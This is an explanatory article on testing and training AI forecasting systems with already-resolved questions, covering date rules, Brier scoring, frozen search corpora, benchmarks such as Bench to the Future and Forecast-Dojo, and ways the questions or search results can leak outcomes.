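# Using already-resolved past cases to train and test AI forecasters

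## What is a test on already-resolved cases, and why use one?

AI forecasters are systems that assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a central bank will cut rates in the autumn or who will win an election. Most of the ones researchers now study run on large language models, which can read the news and reason about it. Researchers can't grade a forecast until they know the outcome, which can mean waiting months or years. This slows testing, and it slows training even more, because a model that learns from outcomes needs many of them.

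One way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to use resolved questions, which are questions about the world whose outcomes are already known. The tester picks an earlier date, gives the system only what the public knew by then, asks for a probability, and scores it immediately. This is called a backtest, or sometimes pastcasting, hindcasting or retrospective forecasting. The alternative is a live test, in which the forecaster commits to a probability before the outcome has occurred and is scored afterward.

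Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the live test the gold standard, because the answer doesn't exist yet and no forecaster can look it up. For *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), researchers entered forecasting agents in three weekly rounds of the live benchmark FutureX in September 2026 and got their results about two weeks after each submission. Even a live test needs a firm deadline. On a second live benchmark, ForecastBench, the same researchers threw out every forecast that an agent finished after the deadline, since an agent with a search tool could by then have found the result.

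In the question set used in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the average question took 42 days to resolve. Developers tune a forecaster in rounds (try some prompts, keep the best, then vary the number of articles it reads), and they need scores from each round before they can start the next. If each round took 42 days, they could complete eight or nine a year. With already-resolved questions, they can score each round as soon as the computer finishes running the forecaster.

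Live tests have drawbacks besides the time they take. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that a live question set consists of whatever is pending at the time, so two systems tested in different months answer different questions and their scores aren't directly comparable. Researchers also can't run the same live test twice, which is largely why Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, built a replay of January to March 2026. News articles arrive day by day, and 330 questions resolve along the way. A researcher can rerun those three months with a different memory or search tool and see what changes.

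With a backtest, we can no longer be certain that the forecaster is forecasting, because the outcome already exists. It is on the web, it may be in the model's training data, and sometimes the choice of question gives it away. Any route by which later information enters the test is called leakage. A backtest with leakage measures the ability to look up answers, even though its results are reported as forecasting skill.

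### The three dates

Whether a resolved question is a fair test depends first on the order of three dates. The as-of date is the past date from which the system must forecast. The resolution date is the day the outcome became known. The training cutoff is the date on which the model's training data ends, according to its developer.

Wang and colleagues give a good example. Their question, posed as of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics released the figure on 13 August. The question works even though the quarter had ended by 1 July, because what matters is when the information came out, and nobody outside the statistics office could read the figure on 1 July. We can place three imaginary models on this timeline.

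| Training cutoff | Order of the dates | What training could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | cutoff, as-of date, resolution | Nothing from the last three months before the forecast |
| 31 July 2026 | as-of date, cutoff, resolution | A month of news that no forecaster had on 1 July, but not the figure |
| 30 September 2026 | as-of date, resolution, cutoff | The figure itself |

We would learn very little from a good score by the September model on this question, because the growth figure may be stored in its parameters.

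The July model's training data can't contain the outcome, so in principle the test is clean. But the model has a month more information than anyone who forecast on 1 July, which matters if the tester wants to compare it with human forecasts from that day. Strict designs therefore exclude this case. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) requires the training cutoff to fall on or before the as-of date, and the as-of date to fall before the resolution date. Halawi and colleagues similarly discarded every question that was open across their dividing date. The tester can also fix the problem easily by moving the as-of date forward and asking the July model for its forecast as of 31 July.

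The March model passes the strict rule but lacks the April, May and June news that a human forecaster would have used. Unless it can search, it answers from outdated background knowledge. All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without search scored better with it. The search tool must also stop at the as-of date, which is why many builders replace the live web with a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of documents captured before the outcome.

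The time between the as-of date and the resolution date affects how hard a question is, and test designers choose very different gaps. In the UK growth question, the forecast is made six weeks before resolution. Ma and colleagues let their models search up to the day before resolution. Both are backtests, but a system that forecasts well a day ahead may not do so six weeks ahead.

These rules leave only a few months of history for backtesting a current model. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which has a stated cutoff of July 2025. With web access off, the model can't name the winner of the November 2025 New York mayoral race, so the race makes a usable test question. Testing on events a year old or more would require a model from the previous generation, and FutureSearch expects that to reduce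 quality drastically.

The window also moves as developers adopt models with later cutoffs, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as a result. The cutoff is also less exact than the table suggests. Paleka and colleagues treat the published date as a guideline, not a guarantee, and Ma and colleagues call it a proxy.

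### Scoring a probability

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25, so any forecaster with some skill ought to score lower than that.

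The score squares the difference so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 1 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report gets the best expected score. Plain accuracy, which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5, isn't strictly proper because it scores forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

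The score comes out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from studying the grading system when they should have been studying the weather. His example has ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another does best by saying 0.3 every time, which scores 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier summed the error over "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice these, and his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

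That 0.3 is a base rate, the share of questions of a given kind that resolve yes. Brier scores are hard to compare across tests with different base rates. Someone who knows nothing about the individual cases but always states the correct base rate b gets an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions, where b is 0.5, but only 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A low score can therefore simply mean that the test had many questions about unlikely events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test made up of equal numbers of these two kinds of question. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-flip questions scores 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

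Papers also report calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 0.8 on fifty questions, about forty should resolve yes. Researchers measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of yes outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to act on a probability needs good calibration, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. Assigning each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will be pope. Giving five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 about half a percent, with the eventual pope among the five, is far more informative but worse calibrated. The informed forecast does get the better Brier score, roughly 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the flat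 one.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians were testing forecasting methods on past data long before language models existed. They would cut a data series at some date, fit a method to the earlier part, and check its predictions against the later part. Spyros Makridakis organised a large early contest of this kind, the M-Competition, whose results appeared in 1982. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, describe it as comparing 21 methods, generally on 1,001 economic time series. Econometricians call such exercises "pseudo out-of-sample" forecasts, which Hansen and Timmermann (2015) explain as simulating how forecasts could have been generated in real time.

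*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) is the standard review. Tashman complained that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but had never formally analysed how to set up the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. He recommended rolling the cut-off point forward through the series, re-estimating the method each time, and testing on several periods instead of one. This advice still applies to language-model backtests, because when all the questions share a single as-of date, one surprise in the news can sway many of them together.

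Such tests are routine in finance. FutureSearch gives the example of a rule to buy any company priced below ten times last year's earnings. To test it, an analyst lists every company that ever met the condition and computes what holding them would have returned. Many rules look profitable in these tests and then stop working, often because someone tuned them to fit the past. But the test is possible because the rule contains no knowledge of history that could contaminate the result. Nobody backtests human traders, because a trader can't forget how the 2016 Brexit vote went and so can't say what she would have done before it.

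Language models have world knowledge, as people do, but it stops at a certain date. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* that this cutoff makes it possible to train models on past cases. No one can train a person to predict the Soviet collapse from the standpoint of 1980, they wrote, because the person knows the ending, but a model could learn from such cases. An earlier trial tested GPT-3 on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, without filtering them by date, so some of the answers would have been in the training data.

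Their dataset, Autocast, has 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, about half of them still unresolved at the time, plus more than 200 gigabytes of news arranged by date. They trained on questions from before mid-2021 and tested on ones that resolved in the year after. A random split could have put a question about President Biden's stimulus bill in the training set and "Will Trump win the 2020 election?" in the test set, giving away the answer. On yes/no questions, the best model reached 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowd forecast, which is the combined probability of a group of human forecasters or a market at a stated date, reached 92%. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up on the same data, kept the mid-2021 boundary and repeated the original paper's warning that testing a model whose training data runs past that point no longer reproduces the conditions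 of real forecasting.

By 2024 every serious model had training data from after that date, so Halawi and colleagues built a new dataset. They collected 48,754 questions from five platforms and filtered them down to 5,516 yes/no questions. The 914 test questions all opened on or after the new dividing date of 1 June 2023, which was later than their models' training cutoffs. In their forecasting system, a language model wrote search queries and fetched dated news articles, GPT-3.5 filtered and summarised the articles, and two versions of GPT-4 produced three forecasts each, which the system combined using a trimmed mean. To give one of the two versions extra training, the researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning on old questions, kept the 13,253 whose forecasts beat the crowd's without differing too much from it, and trained on the most recent 6,000.

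The full system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, where lower is better. Using only untrained GPT-4, it scored 0.186, and without the news articles as well, it scored 0.206. On these numbers, search improved the score nearly three times as much as training did. The system did slightly better than the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on early forecasts for questions where the crowd was unsure and the system had found at least five relevant articles.

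Those models are now outdated. Wang and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and six other recent models on 287 questions posed as of July 2026. They found the leading agents as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, though only 54 of the questions had a market price to compare with.

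## How is such a test built?

In October 2025, for example, FutureSearch asked whether Nigeria's union of university staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year, and it saved thousands of web pages as they stood at the time. In 2026 it gave the question and the saved pages to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent read that the union had just begun a two-week warning strike and that its president promised "no going back" from the next one. It put the probability at 72%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed a pay agreement in December, so the question resolved no and the agent's squared error was 0.52. FutureSearch's own agent gave more weight to talks that had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, and its forecast of 30% had a squared error of 0.09.

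*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest built by FutureSearch. Anyone building a backtest has to follow the same steps: find questions, fix an as-of date, save what people could read by then, run the forecaster with access only to that material, and score its answers.

### Finding questions and fixing the date

The easiest source of questions is a forecasting site or prediction market, where other people have already written each question and the rule for settling it. These sites often have a running crowd forecast too, but they limit the builder to the topics they cover. Many teams therefore have a language model write questions from news articles that report an outcome, although questions written this way can reveal their answers.

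Where possible, Wang and colleagues wrote questions without starting from the outcomes. A language model read calendars published before the as-of date of 1 July 2026 and listed releases due after it, such as company earnings and official statistics. A template turned each release into a question, and a fixed rule set the threshold from earlier figures. In the UK growth question, the threshold is the previous quarter's 0.6%. A threshold picked after seeing the result could have hinted at the answer. For one-off events like elections and drug approvals, the model searched older news and the markets open on 1 July. A second model then checked that each question had a clear answer, was still open on 1 July, and revealed nothing that happened after that date.

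Liptay and colleagues started with 1,499 questions and dropped 82 after such checks, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the recorded outcome might be wrong, or people could have known the answer before the question was asked.

Wang and colleagues used one as-of date for the whole test. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, use several for each question. They took 1,568 events from Polymarket and gave an event with n available days about √n forecast dates, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 36 available days gets six. Because the same agent forecasts the same event with more and more news, researchers can see whether it learns anything from the news. The 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested with search tools averaged a Brier score of 0.670 on the early forecast dates and 0.606 on the late ones. Without tools it stayed near 0.77. (These scores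 add up the squared error over every option, so they run from 0 to 2.)

### Capturing what people could read

The live web is a poor record of the past because publishers rewrite pages and search engines re-rank them. FutureSearch builds its frozen corpus by crawling the web for each question while the question is still open. This produces a deep collection on every topic, but FutureSearch has to plan the crawl in advance because it can't go back and crawl for a date it missed.

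The alternative is to use an existing archive. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, continuously collects news pages and records when it captured each one. Wang and colleagues took 20.1 million of its captures and added 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before 1 July. They dated the news pages by capture, which is safe because any page Common Crawl had saved by 30 June must have been public by then. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues took 18.8 million articles from the same source but dated them by the publishers' metadata where they could. If a publisher's date is too early, an article published after the cutoff can be included.

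A news archive also misses some useful information. Wang and colleagues found that their archive alone gave agents about four fifths of the benefit of the archive and a filtered live web combined. But in technology, health and culture, adding the web roughly doubled the benefit. They suggest that these questions often depend on whether an announced event happens as planned, and the deciding information may be on a company or regulator website that a news crawler never visits.

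The date limit has to be enforced outside the model, whatever corpus the test uses. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that the server stores cutoff dates for each question, and the tools return nothing later than those dates, no matter what the agent requests.

FutureSearch (2026) describes its search tool, RetroSearch, on its evaluations page. RetroSearch works as follows:

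1. It sends the agent's query to Google as Google is today.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result and drops the results that have none.
3. A small language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
4. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

This looks much like ordinary search to the agent, although today's Google still ranks the results, so some later knowledge can get in. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web. That suggests the saved pages cover enough, but FutureSearch ran the comparison on its own tool, using 89 research tasks with worked-out answers, not forecasts.

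### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch has published three editions of its benchmark. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which had 299 questions, each with a corpus of tens of thousands of web pages. Newer models' training data soon extended past the dates of those questions.

The second edition, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions that FutureSearch posed in October 2025 and that resolved by the end of December. FutureSearch saved an average of about 10,100 pages for each question. It describes the corpus as 15 million documents, though the detailed count is about 16.2 million, of which 8.7 million are distinct pages. For each question, an agent gets up to ten rounds of searching and reading. It typically reads 5 to 20 pages in full, takes five or six minutes, and costs $0.14 to $0.55.

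The Opus 4.6 agent had a Brier score of 0.131, ahead of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143), GPT-5.4 (0.151) and Grok 4.20 Beta (0.165). According to the dataset release from FutureSearch (2026), 27.3% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who said 27.3% every time would score 0.198. An agent's Brier score equals that 0.198, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus what Liptay and colleagues call refinement, a measure of how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. For Opus 4.6 the penalty was 0.005 and the refinement 0.073, which accounts for its score to within rounding. Grok was better calibrated, with a penalty of 0.003, but it came last because its forecasts stayed too close to the base rate, giving it a refinement of only 0.039.

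A frozen corpus also lets researchers separate finding evidence from judging it. Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research summaries and turned search off. Opus 4.6's score got much worse, from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed, at 0.141. So Opus's lead on this test came from its research.

Liptay and colleagues claim that BTF-2 detects differences of 0.004 in Brier score. Their main comparisons look less precise than that. Opus beat Gemini by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.021, so the test would probably not have detected a true gap of 0.004 between those two agents. The narrowest interval in the main results, from 0.002 to 0.011, is for the difference between two forecasters that each combine several runs, which makes them less noisy than single agents.

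These are paired comparisons. The researcher takes the difference between two agents' scores on each question and averages the differences, so the effect of a question being hard for both agents largely cancels out. The confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so FutureSearch would need four times as many questions to halve it.

This is the main reason for the size of the third edition, BTF-3. FutureSearch's post, written before August 2026, gives 1,907 questions, as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. The latest figure, on FutureSearch's evaluations page in autumn 2026, is 2,386. Of these, 2,015 are yes/no and 371 ask for a number. Agents answer the numeric questions with a probability distribution, which FutureSearch scores with an extension of the Brier score. The pooled score counts each numeric question three times.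 FutureSearch ran the following evaluations between June and August 2026.

| Agent (reasoning effort) | Pooled score | Yes/no | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own agent | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 (extra high) | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
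| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

FutureSearch ranks its own agent first on its own benchmark. It wrote the questions, built the search tool, ran the competitors, and uses the benchmark to develop the agent. FutureSearch acknowledges in its post that a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps iterating against, and says it relies on live tournaments run by other people as the real test. The agent combines several runs, including some by Claude Opus 5, and beats Claude Opus 5 by only about 0.005. On BTF-2, averaging four agents beat the best of them by the same amount. Epoch AI leaves FutureSearch's entry out of its chart because the entry isn't a single model.

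The other rows also need careful reading, because GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort and the Claude models ran at extra high. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, and the questions have as-of dates in late April and May 2026, so some of them may break the strict date rule for that model. FutureSearch found no signs that the model knew the outcomes, but acknowledges that fresher background knowledge may have helped it.

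Developers can use such a test to run controlled experiments. One pass over BTF-3 at its earlier size cost about $2,000 and took hours. FutureSearch used it to measure the effect of moving agents from its own software to the model vendors' toolkits, keeping the models, prompts and questions the same. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort showed no significant change. If FutureSearch had tested only GPT-5.5, it would have concluded that vendor toolkits are better in general.

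### Hindcast, FutureSim and OracleProto

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than Forecast-Dojo, replaces the crawled web with Reddit. It uses monthly dumps of 20 Reddit communities from January 2024 to January 2026. Removing deleted, very short and unpopular posts left about 18.3 million documents, nearly all of them comments. A post in a monthly dump stays the same even if its author later edits or deletes it on Reddit.

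Each document is a database row that includes its exact posting time. Every search or lookup requires this time to be before the as-of date, and the database checks each row before returning anything. Searches also skip whole months after the as-of date, so a late post could appear in a search only if both checks failed.

The test has 216 yes/no questions from Polymarket, 106 of which resolved yes. The as-of date is the day before the market closes, or the last day of the archive if that is earlier. The median gap between the as-of date and the close is 23 days. The researchers tested nine small or mid-sized open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with and without the archive. Retrieval from the archive lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1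 got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. The researchers think its long chains of reasoning crowded out the evidence.

The gains depended heavily on the topic. Across the eight models with full logs, the archive corrected 16 more answers than it spoiled on sports and 12 more on awards. On entertainment, it spoiled 31 more than it corrected, mostly on questions about whether a given song would top the Billboard chart that week. Almost all such questions resolve no, and models without search tend to answer no. Models with search found excited fans and treated their excitement as evidence that the song would reach number one.

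These results have two limitations. The models are weak by 2026 standards, and without the archive, five of the nine did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The team also kept only markets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly favoured the side that later won, which is bound to make retrieval look useful.

In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues put all the questions on a single timeline that moves forward day by day, whereas each Hindcast question stands alone with its own as-of date. The agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 7.12 million news articles, and another 244,000 arrive over the next 88 days. The environment itself offers only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day. The agent decides which questions to revisit, keeps its own notes, and learns the outcome of each question once its date has passed.

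Questions in FutureSim have no list of options, so the agent must propose up to five possible answers per question and give each a probability. The score is one minus the summed squared error, so a confident correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a confident wrong answer scores −1. GPT 5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of questions, while the open-weight models scored below zero and would have scored higher by not answering. Those runs used each model's standard coding software. With added forecasting guidelines and a more structured memory, the models that had scored below zero scored above it.

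A FutureSim score therefore measures note-keeping and persistence along with forecasting. The researchers saw models treat guesses in their old notes as established facts, and one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, gave forecasts on only 37% of the questions. The test suits studies of how agents adapt over months better than comparisons of forecasting skill, partly because all 330 questions draw on news from a single quarter.

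OracleProto uses live web search and tries to filter the results. Ma and colleagues took 300 past questions from the FutureX benchmark and let models run up to four searches on each through a commercial search engine that filters pages by date. A separate language model then checks each result's title, address, date and snippet, and removes anything that seems to contain later information. This second model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it can't filter the evidence to favour one side.

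To check the filter, the researchers audited 10,000 results that had passed it. A stronger model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as containing facts from after the cutoff. Human checkers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. This rate is low, but an agent may read several results on each question and needs only one leak to learn the answer.

The filter also removes a lot of legitimate evidence. In a separate comparison of four models, it kept only about 40% to 43% of results and removed others that people could have read at the time, including schedules and speculation. The remaining results still raised scores by 11 to 19 points out of 100 compared with no search. Unlike a crawled corpus, this method lets Ma and colleagues reuse a question for any new model whose cutoff is early enough, without a new crawl. However, the models pick from listed options and give no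 probabilities, so OracleProto can't measure calibration.

### Scoring against the crowd

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is good. In the formula for the expected score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², let q now be the event's true probability and p the agent's forecast. Even a perfect forecaster's score includes the first term, which makes up most of the score on uncertain questions. The expected score of a crowd forecast m, made on the same day, includes the same term, so subtracting it from the agent's leaves (p − q)² − (m − q)². The agent has the better expected score only if its forecast was closer to q than the crowd's was.

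The model's forecast and the human forecast it is compared with have to come from the same date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with two prices from the prediction market Manifold. These are the closing price when the question resolved, which serves as an upper limit on the human crowd's performance, and the last price on or before the model's training cutoff. The people who set the closing price may have had months more news than a model without search, so only the earlier price is a fair comparison for such a model.

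Comparing a forecaster with the crowd can mislead if the forecaster can see the crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system of that name, gives an example from ForecastBench. The best language-model forecaster in the benchmark's original results had the market price in its prompt and scored 0.109 on the market questions, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. AIA Forecaster, which could also see the price, scored 0.075, so a system can improve on the price. But neither system's score measures how well it would do on a question that has no market.

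In a backtest, an agent can find the market price from 1 July in its search results and repeat it. If the researcher then reports that the agent is as accurate as the market, the comparison is circular. Wang and colleagues therefore block pages on known prediction-market sites, and the Forecast-Dojo team never shows its agents the prices. This helps, but a news article that quotes the betting odds could still get through.

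Forecast-Dojo, by Ye and colleagues, also proposes scoring an agent's edge over the crowd directly. Its measure, Information-α, is the agent's log score minus the market's. A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the agent gave that outcome 0.6 and the market gave it 0.5, the agent is ahead by 0.18. An agent that copies the market price on every question gets exactly zero, though its log score alone could make it look skilled.

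By this measure, all 12 models in Forecast-Dojo did worse than the market, with or without tools. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged −0.104. Its Brier score was 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. The market's score improved from 0.597 in the first third of an event to 0.438 in the last, much more than the agents' scores did. The comparison may be partly unfair to the agents, since traders could use information that isn't in the news archive. However, the researchers also removed events where the market already gave the eventual outcome a probability close to 1, which excluded some of the market's easiest successes.

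Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that leading agents match Polymarket. Their agents include newer models and can search a filtered live web, which could explain some of the difference. But the finding is based on those 54 priced questions, and FutureSearch gives little weight to comparisons on a few dozen questions because almost any two competent systems come out tied at that size. Forecast-Dojo's test provides better evidence because it covers 230 events, though it used older models.

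Hindcast's team collected a market price for every question, but the main results don't include the market's score, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-32B's 0.179 is better or worse than the traders' score. Ye and colleagues also define a measure of how far each forecast is from the market price, but it doesn't measure an edge over the market because it doesn't distinguish forecasters who were right to disagree with the market from those who were wrong.

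A model's edge over the market also means little if the market price carries little information. On Manifold, the person who creates a market sets its opening probability, which defaults to 0.5. When nobody had placed a bet before a model's training cutoff, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* uses this opening probability as the crowd forecast. A model that beats the crowd forecast on those questions may have beaten only the default setting.

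## How can the questions and the search results give away the outcome?

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in September 2022, so the answer is no, and a tester in 2025 might include the question in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues use this example to show that a forecaster can get the answer right without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have confirmed a yes. Because the backtest uses only resolved questions, the forecaster can infer that the answer is no.

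Logical leakage occurs when a question's presence in the test set reveals its answer. A forecaster can answer the question about the Queen's death without having read about it, given only the rough date of the test. The same reasoning gives a yes when the question is whether something will happen by a date after the test. For example, if a time traveller from 2035 knows whether we will find alien life before 2040 and asks you to predict it, you should say yes, because in 2035 she couldn't know that the answer was no.

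### Questions that resolve early

A question about whether an event will happen within ten years can resolve yes at any time, but it can resolve no only at the end. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, each about a different event that has a 10% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. After two years, about 190 of the questions (1 − 0.9² = 19%) will have resolved, all of them yes. After ten years, about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will have resolved yes and the other 35% no. A tester who collects every resolved question after two years therefore gets a set with no examples of the events that won't happen.

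This distorts the scores even if the forecaster can't detect that it is in a backtest. A forecaster that gives every event the correct 65% has a Brier score of about 0.12 on the 190 questions, while one that gives every event 95% scores 0.0025. Over all 1,000 questions, after the full ten years, the first would score about 0.23 and the second about 0.32, which is worse than answering 50% every time, so the early test ranks the worse forecaster higher. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best score could end up with an overconfident forecaster without meaning to exploit the flaw.

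Published datasets have a milder version of this problem. Halawi and colleagues took questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but didn't remove those that could have stayed open for much longer, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way and so needed no forecasting. They also looked at *PROPHET* (2025), a benchmark that pairs forecasting questions with relevant news articles. At least 10% of its questions were trivial for anyone who knew that all the benchmark's questions had resolved by August 2024.

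If the 3.8% share holds for the 914 test questions, it comes to about 35 of them. A forecaster that answered those 35 perfectly, instead of scoring its usual 0.179 on them, would improve its overall score by about 0.007. That is small compared with the 0.030 gap between the system and the human crowd, but as large as the improvement Halawi and colleagues got from extra training.

Nobody has shown that their models took advantage of this. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any published result, and that trivial questions might not change how models rank. The comparison with people seems to me more likely to be distorted than the comparison between models, because the people gave their probabilities while the questions were open and couldn't know that an answer would arrive by January 2024.

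The second test set in *AIA Forecaster* has a similar weakness. Its 322 questions are all the prediction markets on the chosen topics that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, except those that had little trading or lasted less than a week. A market on whether something will happen by a given date resolves yes as soon as it happens. The set therefore includes markets where the event came early but leaves out similar markets that were still open in late May, which produces a surplus of yes answers. The team told its models only the closing date originally posted for each market, so the prompt doesn't reveal that a market resolved early, but the surplus remains.

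Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. In practice, this means checking the question's deadline, not the date it resolved. FutureSearch's question about a Nigerian university strike had a deadline at the end of 2025, so a tester can use it from January 2026. The tester can't use the Sudan question until 2036, even if everyone already knows the answer. A tester with the 1,000 imaginary questions would have to wait ten years before using any of them, and could then use them all.

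Using only questions from after a model's training cutoff makes long-range forecasting very hard to backtest. If the cutoff is nine months before the test, no question can have a horizon of more than nine months. This window is shrinking as developers release models sooner after their training cutoffs. Such a backtest therefore can't show how well a current model forecasts several years ahead.

It also leaves fewer questions overall. Manifold users resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, but some were about things like whether the question's author would lift weights that day. Testers often screen out such questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters. In every month, more than half the questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this screen also discards many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly,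 before many people have seen them. A tester who applies both rules therefore loses fast questions as well as the slow ones that the first rule removes.

### Questions written after the event

Questions that a language model writes from later news articles can give away the outcome in a different way, by including specific details of what happened. Daily Oracle, a question set by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) that tracks how models' forecasts change as their training data ages, consists of such questions. One that resolved yes asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another, which also resolved yes, asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to cover several brands and a total of 133,500 cases.

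Nobody would have asked either question in advance, so the detail in each one gives away the outcome. A sensible forecaster who took the Detroit question at face value might say 1% and get a Brier score of 0.98, while one who realised that the question's author had a news report to hand might say 95% and score 0.0025. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle consists of questions this specific, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

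News articles also leave out most of what doesn't happen. A local paper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but no paper reports that schools in Washington are staying open. So questions written from the news will contain too many surprises and too few cases where nothing changed.

A related problem is survivorship bias. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what revenue it would report for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about a company after it closes, so a model that generates questions from news from autumn 2025 is unlikely to produce that question. The resulting test would contain too many companies that survived.

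To measure how much a question's wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained a classifier on DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 whose training data predates the events in question. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. They report an accuracy of over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes/no questions in the main text, but up to 80% on its four-option questions in the appendix. It isn't clear which is right, but either result is far better than chance, which would be 50% on the yes/no questions (after balancing) and 25% on the four-option ones. When they rebuilt the question generator with a newer model and better prompts, the classifier still got 55% on four-option questions.

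On questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59%. Some of its success may be legitimate, since a good forecaster would also use a question's wording to infer what kind of event it is about and how common such events are. But base rates alone seem unlikely to explain how a model with no news since 2021 reached 80%, when the same method barely beats guessing on questions written in advance.

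One partial fix is to pair each question with a slightly altered version that resolves the other way. This balances the yes and no answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions were still too specific. A better approach is to write questions from material that existed before the as-of date. Wang and colleagues did this where they could, using calendars of scheduled releases.

### Does Hindcast select easier questions?

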